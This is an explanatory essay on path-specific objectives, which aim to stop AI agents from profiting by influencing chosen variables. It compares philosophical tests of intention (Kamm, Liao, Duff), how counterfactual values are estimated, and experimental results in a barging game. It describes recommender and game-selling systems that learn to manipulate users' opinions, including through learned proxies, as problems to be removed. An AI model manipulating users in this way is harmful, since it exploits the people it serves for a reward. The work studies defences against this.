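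Sometimes the constant and the natural value are the same and both lead to harm. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and does nothing about it. Under both his initial and his natural preferences, the system should therefore encourage him, and it turns him into a poet who rates his situation at −10 at every step. The change in what he wants is a side effect, and the system gains nothing from it.

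### Profiting from harm

A designer may also prefer a constant because they don't want the agent to profit from a harm, even one it had no part in causing. Suppose an agent sets prices for a chain of shops, and a storm cuts off a town. The storm would have happened anyway, so the natural value includes it, and the agent can raise the price of bottled water as far as the town's residents will pay. With the constant *no storm*, it charges the usual price.

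However, the constant also prevents the agent from sending extra water to the town when the forecast is bad. If the objection is to the price, a price cap addresses it directly and still lets the agent prepare. A constant makes more sense when the designer cannot describe the objectionable kind of profit well enough to write such a rule.

A designer might also be willing to let the agent take advantage of accidents but not of harm it caused itself. Restarting the baseline at each decision treats the two alike. If the agent stumbles into the person and knocks them into the river, the next decision starts with the person already there, and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues accept this when the push is accidental. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem with side-effect penalties that restart the baseline at every step. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt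 and the vase falls off the end some steps later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase. The penalty therefore misses the breakage unless it also accounts for future effects when the agent puts the vase down.

The alternative is to measure from the start of the episode, so that Z is always where the person would have been if the agent had taken the long way from the beginning. The table shows which route the agent then takes once the person is in the river, assuming that a person it knocked in would otherwise have stayed on the path:

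| Value used for the person's position | Person slipped unaided | Agent knocked them in |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at *path* | Long way | Long way |
| Natural value, measured from the start of the episode | Short way | Long way |
| Natural value, restarted at each decision | Short way | Short way |

The two cases differ only in the middle row. That row is also the hardest to calculate, because after the agent knocks someone in, the designer needs to know whether that person would have fallen anyway.

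## Cases where the counterfactual test misjudges intention

An objective that matches the counterfactual test has the same flaws as the test. Philosophers have found cases where checking whether someone would still act if the action lacked a certain effect seems to give the wrong answer about whether they intended that effect.

### Giving a party because the guests will clean up

One case comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*. A host wants to give a party for fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not give it if that meant cleaning up alone. But the guests will feel indebted and help to clean up, so the host goes ahead.

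According to *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008), Kamm thinks the host acts *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds a third category, effects that an agent acts because of but does not intend.

Suppose the fun is worth 5, the mess costs 8, and grateful guests remove the whole cost of the mess. Let F, M and G be 1 if there is fun, a mess and gratitude, and 0 if not. A party makes all three 1, and staying in makes all three 0. The return is

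U = 5F − 8M(1 − G)

The party returns 5 and staying in returns 0. Suppose that gratitude is the designated variable and staying in is the baseline. Nobody is grateful under the baseline, so the party scores 5 − 8 = −3 and the agent stays in. A constant of *not grateful* gives the same score. The agent therefore counts as having subtractive intent towards the gratitude, because the party is better than staying in only if the guests are grateful. Kamm thinks this verdict is wrong.

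Additive intent gives Kamm's answer. If the host stays in and the guests are grateful anyway, they have no mess to clean up, so the return is 0. If the fun is guaranteed instead, staying in returns 5, the same as throwing the party. The fun is a minimal set by itself, and the gratitude belongs to no minimal set, so the host intends only the fun.

This works because the gratitude is useful only if there is a mess. A discussion on Pruss's blog (2022) calls its value "parasitic" on the party. If the guests' help were worth 8 even in a clean house, a host who stayed in would get 8 from guaranteed gratitude, which is more than the party's 5. The host would then have additive intent towards the gratitude.

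A smaller benefit is enough to change the verdict. Suppose the guests also wash the windows, which is worth 1 with or without a party. The party is now worth 6, and staying in matches it only if both the fun and the gratitude are guaranteed. Kamm makes a similar distinction in her defence of the host. She says that the guests only remove a threat they create, which is different from making the host better off than if they had never come.

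If the guests already owe the host a favour, they would be grateful even if the host stayed in, so the natural value differs from the constant, *not grateful*. The party then scores 5 with the natural value, and the agent throws the party. With the constant, the party still scores −3.

A designer who agrees with Kamm could designate the mess as well as the gratitude. With both at their baseline values, the party scores 5. But the agent would then ignore the mess even when nobody was going to help, and would give parties that actually return −3.

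### Doing something extra to bring the effect about

The barging game also has subtractive intent without additive intent when the alternative is the long way. But it would be strange to say that the agent barges merely *because* the person will end up in the river. The push has no other purpose.

Relative to the short way, which leaves out only the push, the agent does have additive intent.

The party example has no such alternative, but we can add one. Suppose the host could send anonymous invitations, so that the guests would not know whom to thank. An anonymous party returns −3. If the gratitude were guaranteed, it would return 5, the same as a signed party. Relative to the anonymous party, the host has additive intent towards the gratitude. That seems right, because gratitude is the only reason to sign the invitations.

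Kamm uses a similar idea to correct the counterfactual test. In *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025), she imagines attackers who bomb a military facility and expect civilian deaths. The raid is worthwhile only because the community will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. The attackers would therefore call off the raid if they knew nobody would die, so the counterfactual test implies that they intend the deaths.

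Kamm disagrees. She asks what the attackers would do if they learned after the raid that the civilians had survived. In her view, if they would take no additional step to kill them, even one that was easy, safe and undetectable, they did not intend the deaths. The push in the barging game and the signature on the invitation are both additional steps of this kind.

Liao doubts that the distinction between *because* and *in order to* matters morally. In his Dinner Case, we invite a wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of the evening. We foresee that the friend will insist on paying, and we would not extend the invitation if we expected to pay ourselves. Liao thinks we are treating the friend as a "walking check book", even if we resolve to reach for the bill and refuse the friend's first offer.

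If Liao is right, an agent that could give the party but doesn't has not necessarily made a mistake. A designer may not want an agent to rely on people's sense of obligation, whether or not the agent counts as intending to create it.

### The trolley on the loop

Kamm applies her doctrine to a problem from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can redirect it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people accept redirecting it. In Thomson's Loop Case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would kill them from behind if hitting the one person did not stop it.

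Thomson thinks redirecting the trolley is still permissible, since an extra bit of track should make no difference. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that people typically judge it less permissible with the loop than without it.

The loop's extra track does make a difference under a path-specific objective. One such objective counts 5 if the five survive and −1 if the one dies, and its designated variable is whether the trolley hits the one. Without the loop, redirecting scores 5 when the hit is removed, so the agent redirects. With the loop, removing the hit lets the trolley carry on and kill the five. Redirecting then scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so even a tiny penalty for pulling the lever makes the agent do nothing. Setting the variable to the constant *no hit* gives the same result as using its natural value, because the trolley reaches the one only if someone redirects it.

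Whether there is additive intent depends on how the modeller writes the equations. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, the trolley stops whenever it hits the person on the side track. If that hit is guaranteed, the five survive even if nobody pulls the lever, so under the test, the agent who pulls it intends the hit.

In Kamm's view, the trolley first threatens the five from the front, and redirecting it creates a second threat from behind. A model with two threats has the same structure as the party, with the threat from behind as the mess and the hit as the cleaning up. Guaranteeing the hit would not help the five if the trolley were still coming at them from the front, so there is no additive intent towards the hit.

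Liao objects that nobody would separately aim to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, since the aim is to stop it from hitting them at all. But the additive verdict depends on whether a hit on the side track would save the five if nobody redirected the trolley, not on how we describe the aim. One trolley cannot be on both tracks, so the guarantee describes an impossible situation, and the two models specify its details differently.

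### Two reasons that are each enough

Kamm also argues that someone who redirects the trolley need not be willing to give it an extra push if it would otherwise jump over the one person. In her view, this suggests that they do not intend the hit. Liao replies with a case in which our mortal enemy asks us to pass a tray of nuts at a party, unaware that it contains a kind he is deathly allergic to. We realise that the nuts will kill him, and we pass the tray. Liao says that we intend to kill him, even if we would try nothing else if he decided not to eat them.

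The counterfactual test can miss this intention too, because etiquette already gives us a reason to pass the tray. Suppose politeness is worth 1 to us and our enemy's death is worth 10, so passing the tray is worth 11 and refusing is worth 0. Without the death, passing the tray would still be worth 1, so we would still pass it.

Kamm's own statement of the test avoids this mistake. She asks whether the absence of the effect would give the agent at least *some* reason not to act, or to switch to an act that does produce the effect. An agent who would act anyway for other reasons may still have intended the effect. In the nuts case, removing the death lowers the return from 11 to 1, so the death was a reason for passing the tray. Her version is closer to an instrumental control incentive, which requires only that removing the effect change the return.

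But if each reason makes the other unnecessary, removing one does not change the return at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. In one version, each death is worth 50 to Louis. The table adds two other ways in which he might gain, and assumes that the bomb costs 1 and that Louis never gets caught:

| What Louis gains | Plant the bomb | Plant it, but Sibella survives | Plant it, but both survive | No bomb, but Sibella dies anyway | No bomb, but both die anyway |
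|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if either dies | 99 | 99 | −1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 for each death | 99 | 49 | −1 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 only if both die | 99 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 100 |

Let W be Rufus's death and Z be Sibella's. If Louis gains when either dies, his return has the form *W or Z*. He would gain just as much if only Sibella survived, so he would still plant the bomb, and even under Kamm's version of the test he has no reason not to. The same would be true if only Rufus survived. Testing the deaths one at a time would suggest that Louis intended neither, although he has no other reason to plant a bomb.

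The set-based definitions of intent avoid this mistake. Under Carey's subtractive definition, the two deaths together are a minimal set, because Louis would not plant the bomb if it killed nobody. Under the additive definition, each death alone is a minimal set, because Louis would not plant the bomb if either person were going to die anyway.

If Louis gains only when both people die, his return has the form *W and Z*, and the pattern is reversed. Ruling out either death is enough to stop him from using the bomb, but he would give it up only if both deaths were guaranteed anyway. If he instead gains 50 for each death, both definitions have to treat the two deaths as a pair.

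Designating Sibella's death alone therefore stops Louis only if he needs both deaths. In the other two versions, he plants the bomb whether the designer uses the constant *alive* or the natural value. Designating both deaths together stops him in every version, because planting the bomb then has a downside and no benefit.

The constant *alive* and the natural value differ if Sibella is going to die that day anyway and the designer designates only her death. If either death is enough for Louis, he plants the bomb with the constant, but not with the natural value, because he then gets his 100 without it. If he needs both deaths, he doesn't plant the bomb with the constant, but with the natural value he plants it to kill Rufus. Neither replacement makes up for leaving Rufus's death out of the designation.

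Even the set-based definitions can miss a reason when one good outcome causes another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying lowers utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job that follows from them raises it by another 10. Either outcome would be reason enough to study, and it seems natural to say that the student intends both. But if the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and the student would have a utility of 20 without studying and 19 with studying. The student would therefore not study, so the grades are a minimal set by themselves. If only the job were guaranteed, the student would still study, so the job is in no minimal set and does not count as intended.

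Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, because the student would stop studying if both were guaranteed, but not if only one were. The subtractive definition has the same problem and the same solution. To find every reason for an action, a designer therefore has to represent each benefit separately from the event that produces it.

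### Needing people only to seem dead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A strategic bomber, which the encyclopedia calls a tactical bomber, attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Even if both kill the same number of civilians, the doctrine forbids the terror bombing but may permit the strategic bombing.

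Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, objected that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. The plan would still work if they then got up unharmed, so perhaps the terror bomber does not intend their deaths either.

Philosophers call it the closeness problem when an intended effect and a supposed side effect are hard to separate. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an older example in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and floodwater is rising behind him. The people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They could say that they intend only to clear the opening, and that the man's death is a side effect of blowing him out of it.

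In a causal model, the verdict on the terror bomber depends on where the appearance of death comes from. There are two possible graphs:

- **Chain:** bombing → deaths → appearance of death → surrender.
- **Fork:** bombing → deaths, and separately bombing → appearance of death → surrender.

Suppose surrender is worth 10 to the bomber, the raid costs 1, and the deaths do not matter to the bomber in themselves. With the deaths as the designated variable, the scores are:

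| Value used for the deaths | Chain: raid | Chain: no raid | Fork: raid | Fork: no raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | −1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

In the chain, the agent does not bomb when the deaths are held fixed, whether or not they occur. Without deaths the raid achieves nothing, and if the deaths happen regardless, the enemy surrenders without a raid. In the fork, the agent bombs in both cases because the deaths do not affect the return. The natural value is always one of these two, so holding the deaths at it gives the same verdict as holding them at a constant, whatever would have happened under the baseline.

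Additive and subtractive intent are also present in the chain and absent in the fork. The fork has the same shape as the strategic bomber's graph, with the appearance of death in place of the destruction of the factory. If the fork is the right model of terror bombing, the counterfactual test cannot distinguish the terror bomber from the strategic bomber.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies to Bennett that the bomber's chosen way of making the civilians seem dead is to make them dead. The chain therefore runs from their deaths to their seeming dead.

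Bennett is right that the deaths add nothing once the appearance is fixed, but this is also true in the chain and of other means to an end. For example, the agent in the barging game only needs the person to be off the path, and the strategic bomber only needs the factory to stop production. The counterfactual test removes the deaths and lets the appearance change with them, rather than holding the later steps fixed, so Bennett's objection does not affect its verdict in the chain.

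The fork is a better model if the enemy never sees casualties and judges the raid by the smoke. An agent may also treat a chain as a fork if its score relies on a learned proxy for the deaths.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* acknowledges that its reply does not cover every case. In one of its examples, a magnate will give billions to famine relief only if someone follows his instructions exactly, the first of which is to buy a gun. Suppose the last instruction is to fire the gun at a stranger, and the magnate will pay whether or not the stranger dies. The death has no effect on the payment, so an agent trained with the death as its designated variable would fire under either value of that variable.

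Another response is to treat the two effects as one variable. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of the Loop Case, if the hit and the death are separate variables, the agent intends the trolley to hit the person but does not intend the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death too. They think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine a hit that does not kill.

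### Designating the effect on the person

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revises the doctrine of double effect so that it does not matter whether the terror bomber intends the deaths. His version counts against any choice that involves directly intending to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the agent does not intend the harm. He thinks such choices presume that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

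In a path-specific objective, this would mean designating whether the blast reaches the civilians instead of whether they die. If nothing else would have bombed them, setting that variable to either its natural value or the constant *no blast* removes both the deaths and the appearance of death. The terror raid then scores −1, even if the appearance does not depend on the deaths. The strategic raid keeps its score because it still destroys the factory.

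McMahan (1994), in *Revising the doctrine of double effect*, agrees that the traditional doctrine needs revising. He argues that the doctrine becomes limitlessly permissive if people intend only what is strictly necessary to their plan. He criticises Quinn's version but builds on it.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that Quinn's justification of the doctrine would make some permissible acts wrong, because people can do them for the very reasons that Quinn finds objectionable.

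Kamm gives an example of a permissible act done for a bad reason. An attacker is assaulting an innocent person, and the only way to stop the assault is to injure the attacker. A bystander has no duty to take the risk, but steps in because he recognises the attacker as an enemy. Kamm thinks the act is permissible even though the bystander wants only to injure an enemy. If the injury is the designated variable, an agent with the bystander's motives would gain nothing by stepping in, and the assault would continue. Matching the agent's intention can therefore rule out an act the designer would want to allow.

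Liao notes that Quinn allows an agent to use someone harmfully if the benefit is large enough, though he requires a larger benefit than he would to justify an equally harmful side effect. A path-specific objective makes no exception for large benefits.

### Whether the action would have failed

Another test is whether the action would have failed without the effect, since an action fails at least in part if an intended effect does not occur. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff discusses a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend the deaths, because his action would not have failed if everyone had survived.

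The phrase "at least in part" helps when an agent has several reasons for acting. If Louis gains 50 from each death, his plan partly fails if Sibella survives, even though he would have planted the bomb to kill Rufus alone. The test still does not count her death as intended if either death alone would have earned him the full 100.

The failure test may also handle the party case better. If the guests went home without helping, the host would regret the party, but it would still have been fun, which was its purpose. One could reply that a party the host regrets has failed, so the answer depends on what counts as success.

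The terror bomber is harder to judge with the counterfactual test. The raid fails if the bombs miss and nobody dies, but it succeeds if the civilians survive and look dead. As with Bennett's objection, the test's result depends on whether the appearance of death is removed along with the deaths.

Duff deals with such cases by asking whether the two effects are inseparable. Someone who decapitates a person to test a new guillotine cannot plausibly say that the death was only a side effect. Duff first considers whether one effect logically entails the other, but finds this is not always clear. He then suggests asking whether one can occur without the other.

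Duff gives the example of a man who blows up a plane in mid-air to collect the insurance on its cargo. The man would still collect the money if the passengers somehow survived. If their deaths are the designated variable, the explosion therefore gets its full score whether they die or survive, and the counterfactual test implies that he doesn't intend to kill them. Duff nevertheless thinks he surely intends to, perhaps because destroying the plane includes destroying everything in it.

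Duff makes a similar distinction between two pilots attacking a munitions factory. One bombs the whole town and therefore intends to kill the people in it, because this pilot does not aim at the factory as distinct from the town. The other aims only at the factory and can deny this intention, even if some bombs are certain to miss and kill civilians. A designer could follow Duff by using a single designated variable for the destruction of the town, including the factory, so that the raid on the whole town would receive no reward.

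Duff admits he is unsure where to draw the line, and thinks courts may have to decide such cases one by one. He says some of them depend partly on what the law ought to prohibit. A designer deciding whether to model two effects as one variable or two may face the same kind of question, and choosing between a constant and the natural value does not answer it.

Duff also denies that a lack of intention settles who is responsible. If Barrett was sure his bomb would kill people, Duff would say that he did not *intend* to kill them but did kill them *intentionally*, because their deaths were a reason not to set off the bomb. An agent trained with those deaths as its designated variable would not count them as a reason for or against setting off the bomb.

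## Computing the two values in training, and what trained agents did

The calculations so far used equations that give the return for every combination of action and Z, including ones that never occur. A designer who must learn these returns from trials can find the score with Z held at a constant, but often cannot find the score with Z at its natural value.

### What trials can measure

To measure a controlled effect, the designer sets both the action and Z. In the barging game, the designer would put the person on the path or in the river, send the agent each way many times, and average the returns. To measure barging with the person on the path, someone would have to put them back after the push. Pearl notes that randomising both variables is enough to estimate the controlled effect at any value of Z.

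To find U_{barge,Z_long} for a particular day, the designer has to know where the person would have been that day if the agent had gone the long way. The designer can observe this only by sending the agent the long way, and then the agent cannot barge that day. Trying each plan on a different day does not help, because the person may slip on one day and not the other. Robins and colleagues call U_{a,Z_ā} a cross-world counterfactual for this reason, and point out that no experiment on the action and the mediator corresponds to it.

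A designer usually needs only the average of U_{a,Z_ā}, and trials can supply that under the cross-world independence assumption. In Pearl's general version, there must be some set of background variables W, unaffected by the action or by Z, such that U_{a,z} is independent of Z_ā among cases with the same W. Then

E[U_{a,Z_ā}] = Σ_{w,z} E[U_{a,z} | w] P(Z_ā = z | w) P(w)

Two separate experiments supply the right-hand side. One sets both the action and Z and averages the return for each value of W. The other sets only the action, to ā, and records how often each value of Z occurs.

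In the version of the barging game where rain makes people slip and turns the short way to mud, W is the weather. With Z at its natural value, barging returns 0 in either weather, so the weighted average is correctly 0. Averaging while ignoring the weather gave 0.475.

The designer has to know that the weather matters, and no trial can confirm that a given W is sufficient. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, point out that randomisation cannot enforce cross-world independence and that no data can refute it. A test would need both U_{a,z} and Z_ā for the same case, but they belong to different worlds and so cannot be observed together.

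Sometimes the designer can avoid the assumption by splitting the action. Robins and colleagues propose dividing a treatment into components and running a trial in which people receive only some of them. Taking the short way without the push, for example, returns an observable average of 0.5, the same as U_{barge,Z_long}. For a recommender system, the designer would need a version of each post that attracts the same clicks without changing opinions, which may be impossible to make.

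### A random draw gives a third quantity

Another way to avoid the assumption is to change the question. Instead of giving each case the value Z would have had in that case, the designer draws a value at random from the distribution of Z under the baseline. Statisticians call the resulting comparison an **interventional direct effect**:

IDE(a, ā) = E[U_{a,G}] − E[U_{ā,G}]

Here G is a random draw from the distribution of Z_ā among cases with the same W. In Nguyen and colleagues' college preparation example, the interventional effect uses a value drawn at random from those of all similar students in place of Bo's own value.

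*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) defines the effect without counterfactuals, as the result of setting the action and then drawing the mediator from a chosen distribution. A future trial could carry out this procedure because it doesn't require knowing what would happen in the same case under two different actions.

A constructed example shows how far the result can be from the natural value. A hidden fair coin, which could stand for an unrecorded fact about a user's upbringing, determines both whether the user likes football or chess and what the user's friends post. A personalised page shows those posts, so it earns 1 if the user's taste matches the coin and 0 otherwise. A generic page earns 0.7 whatever the user likes. The generic page is the baseline, taste is the designated variable, and neither page changes anyone's taste.

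| Value used for the user's taste | Personalised page | Generic page | Page the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural value | 1 | 0.7 | Personalised |
| Independent draw from the baseline distribution | 0.5 | 0.7 | Generic |
| Constant (always football) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Generic |

The natural value is whichever of football or chess the coin selects, so the personalised page always earns 1. An independent draw or a constant matches the coin only half the time. The page's actual return is 1, because it does not influence taste. An agent trained with the draw or the constant therefore gives up 0.3 per user without protecting anyone from influence.

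Didelez and colleagues add a condition that detects this problem. Drawing Z from its own distribution under an action should give the same results as taking the action. The condition fails here because showing the personalised page earns 1, but showing it and then giving the user a randomly drawn taste earns 0.5.

A designer can fix the draw by making it depend on what is already observable. If the user's present taste is visible and will last, the draw is always correct and the personalised page scores 1. The page also scores 1 if the designer instead uses a constant and resets it to the present taste. But if the coin flip happens only after the agent has chosen a page, the present state contains no information about the result, and the score stays at 0.5.

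Partial information may not be enough. Suppose the designer has a signal that is right about the user's taste 80 per cent of the time. A draw based on the signal matches the coin with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the generic page still wins. With a 90 per cent signal, the probability rises to 0.82 and the personalised page wins. Using the indicated taste as a constant would score 0.8 with the weaker signal, which is closer to the natural value than the draw's 0.68. The draw is guaranteed to have the right average only if the observed information meets Pearl's condition for W.

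### When trials leave the answer open

In this example, simply showing the personalised page reveals that it earns 1. The designer loses that shortcut if the page itself changes tastes. Suppose it turns everyone who sees it into a football fan, while the coin still determines what they would have liked otherwise. Trials would then give these results:

- With the personalised page, every user likes football and the page earns 1 half the time.
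- If someone makes the user like chess after seeing the page, it still earns 1 half the time.
- With the generic page, half the users like football, half like chess, and the page earns 0.7.

All these results would be the same if the personalised page earned 1 when taste and coin differed instead of matched, but its score with the natural value would fall from 1 to 0. Both rules pass the check of Didelez and colleagues.

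Robins and colleagues give bounds on the natural effect that do not require cross-world independence. The bounds follow from the fact that the chance of two events both happening is at most the smaller of their separate chances, and at least the sum of those chances minus 1. Under the baseline, a user would like football with probability 0.5. When taste is fixed at football, the personalised page earns a score of 1 with probability 0.5. The chance of both is therefore between 0 and 0.5. The same is true of chess, so the bounds on the page's natural score are 0 and 1, which is the full range of possible scores.

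The bounds are more useful in the rainy barging game. The person would be in the river on 5 per cent of days, and with the person there, barging scores 10 on 95 per cent of days. Both are true on between 0 and 5 per cent of days, so the natural score of barging is between 0 and 0.5. The long way scores 1, so the designer can rank it above barging without knowing barging's exact score.

### Effects over several steps

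With several time steps, even a complete causal diagram and independent exogenous variables may not be enough to compute the objective. For example, a recommender's posts affect how much time a user spends on the site, which may affect the user's later opinions and also directly affects later clicks. If opinions are the designated variable, the objective removes the path through opinions and keeps the direct path from time on the site to clicks. Time on the site must then have its baseline value when it affects opinions and its value under the new posts when it directly affects clicks.

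Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a **recanting witness** because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it takes one value along one path and another value along a second. They proved that experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is none and the exogenous variables are independent.

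One of their examples is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

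The proof uses two models that agree in every experiment. An action can be 0 or 1, and a variable R depends on the action and on a hidden draw with three equally likely results:

| Hidden draw | Model 1: R under action 0 | Model 1: R under action 1 | Model 2: R under action 0 | Model 2: R under action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

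In both models, R equals 1 with probability 2/3 under action 0 and 1/3 under action 1. But changing the action always changes R in the first model, and does so only one-third of the time in the second.

Now let R affect an outcome both directly and through a second variable that copies R. The outcome is 1 if R is 1, if the copy is 1, or if a separate fair coin lands heads. For the path-specific effect, one of the two paths uses R under action 0 and the other uses R under action 1. In the first model, one of these values is always 1, so the outcome is always 1. In the second model, both values are 0 a third of the time, and the outcome is then 1 only if the coin lands heads. The average outcome is therefore 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second, and no experiment can show which is right.

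Farquhar and colleagues accept that this applies to their method. Experiments cannot identify the quantity that a path-specific objective maximises, except for effects over a single time step. An estimate that is wrong but does not depend on the action still removes the incentive to control Z, so the harm from an error is a poor choice of action, as with the generic page.

### Rerunning a simulator

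A simulator avoids the problem because the designer can run the same day twice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate all the random draws for an episode and store them.
2. Run the episode with the baseline action and record Z at every time step.
3. Run it again with the action under consideration and the same random draws, replacing Z with the recorded values.
4. Record the return, which is U_{a,Z_ā} for that episode, and average over many episodes.

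In the coin example, the first run shows the generic page. If the stored coin came up chess, the user likes chess, and the simulator records this. The second run uses the same coin, so the friends post about chess and the personalised page earns 1. A recanting witness also causes no difficulty, because the first run supplies the time on the site that affects opinions and the second supplies the time that affects clicks.

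Each random number has to be used for the same event in both runs. If a push uses an extra random number, every later event may receive a different one, and the person may slip in one run but not the other. The result is then closer to an independent draw than to the natural value.

The simulator also has to contain the right causal model, which can be harder than predicting well. The two models of Avin and colleagues would both predict the results of every experiment perfectly, but one gives a score of 1 and the other 5/6. If the designer wrote the environment, as with a video game, the program determines which score is correct. A simulator learned from data reflects assumptions about what would have stayed the same.

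Recent work has made learned reruns more practical. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent. An ordinary world model generates a new future for each action, whereas theirs starts from a recorded sequence of events and predicts how it would have gone under another action if the environment's randomness had been the same.

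They build such models in two ways. If a simulator can produce pairs of episodes with shared randomness, they train on the pairs. Otherwise, they train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction of the next state. They run it backwards from the observed next state to recover the noise, then forwards from that noise with a different action. When the environment is harder to predict than the effects of actions, their models were easier to learn than ordinary world models and led to better policies.

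Kim and colleagues use the reruns to tell good decisions from good luck during ordinary reward training. They acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment, but any of them will do for this purpose, because the comparison reduces the noise in training without changing its average direction. But a path-specific objective uses the counterfactual return as its score, so a different causal model can change which action is best.

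### When a learned model uses a proxy

A learned model may make replacing Z useless, even if the designer knows exactly what value to use. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection to the recommender system that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions.

The example is a game that sells weapons to its players. The system chooses a new player's first opponent to maximise what the player spends. It can choose a strong opponent with a longsword or an equally strong one with an expensive sword covered in special effects. The two swords are equally good, but a player who loses to the flashy one overrates it and buys it. To remove this manipulation, the designer makes the player's ranking of the weapons the designated variable and fixes it at its original value.

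This works with two swords because either opponent teaches the player the same thing about fighting, so only the ranking can explain the difference in what players buy. With the original ranking, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after facing either opponent, so it has no reason to choose the flashy one.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Losing to a mace changes the player's ranking, but it also teaches the player how people use a mace. The system sees only two kinds of player. To put numbers on it, suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20:

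| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Sword | 5 |
| Mace | Changed | Mace | 20 |
| Mace | Original | Mace | Never observed |

Computing the objective requires the value in the last row, which the system has to predict. If it has learned that spending depends on the ranking, it predicts 5 and the manipulation stops. If it has learned that spending depends on skill, it predicts 20 and keeps choosing the mace. Both models fit all the data the system has seen. Under the second model, fixing the ranking doesn't change the prediction, because the system doesn't use the ranking to predict spending.

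Choosing between a constant and the natural value does not help, because the player's ranking would have stayed at its original value without the match. More data may not help much either, because the few players who learn to use a mace without changing their ranking may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who does not notice how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then treat every player like the artist.

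Tom Everitt replied that he and his co-authors agreed an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Armstrong's answer seems right about the mace. The theorem showing that the incentive is removed applies to the causal model in which the system chooses its actions. If that model leaves out the effect of rankings on spending, the theorem still holds for the model but doesn't explain why the system prefers the mace. In the real game, the mace earns more because of the changed ranking, but the learned model represents the gain as an effect of skill.

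One commenter suggested designating the player's skill as well. That would remove the proxy, but each further designation makes the system less able to pursue its goal. Another remedy is to vary the two causes separately, for example by teaching some players to use a mace without matching them against one. Such an experiment measures a controlled effect, and it would supply the missing row of the table for ordinary players.

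Despite this objection, the method can still remove the reward for changing a user's behaviour when the model has correctly learned what changes it. The same commenter described a system that suggests five posts in turn. A user opens a cat post with probability 0.5 and a first panda post with probability 0.4, and leaves if they don't open a post. Anyone who opens a panda post becomes keen on pandas and opens all the later ones. Showing only pandas gets 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, while showing only cats gets about 0.97. With opinions fixed at their original state, pandas score only about 0.66, so the system shows cats.

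### Results in the barging game

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulated environments. In the barging game, they fixed the person's position at its present value, which is *path* at the start. They compared an ordinary reward maximiser with two agents trained on this objective. One always followed its policy, while the other was "epsilon-greedy", meaning it had a 10 per cent chance at each step of taking a random action instead.

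| Agent | Behaviour | Average return | Score with position fixed | Return with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific, deterministic | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, epsilon-greedy | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after an accidental push | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The deterministic agent earned a tenth of the ordinary agent's return. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a success because the return omits something the designer cares about. The deterministic agent did best on the measure in the last column, which includes the omitted factor.

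The epsilon-greedy agent sometimes pushed the person by accident. The fixed value then became *river*, and the agent deliberately took the short way, which raised its average return to 1.43. With the penalty, it scored slightly below the deterministic agent because of the accidental pushes, but it would have scored even lower if it had kept taking the long way afterwards.

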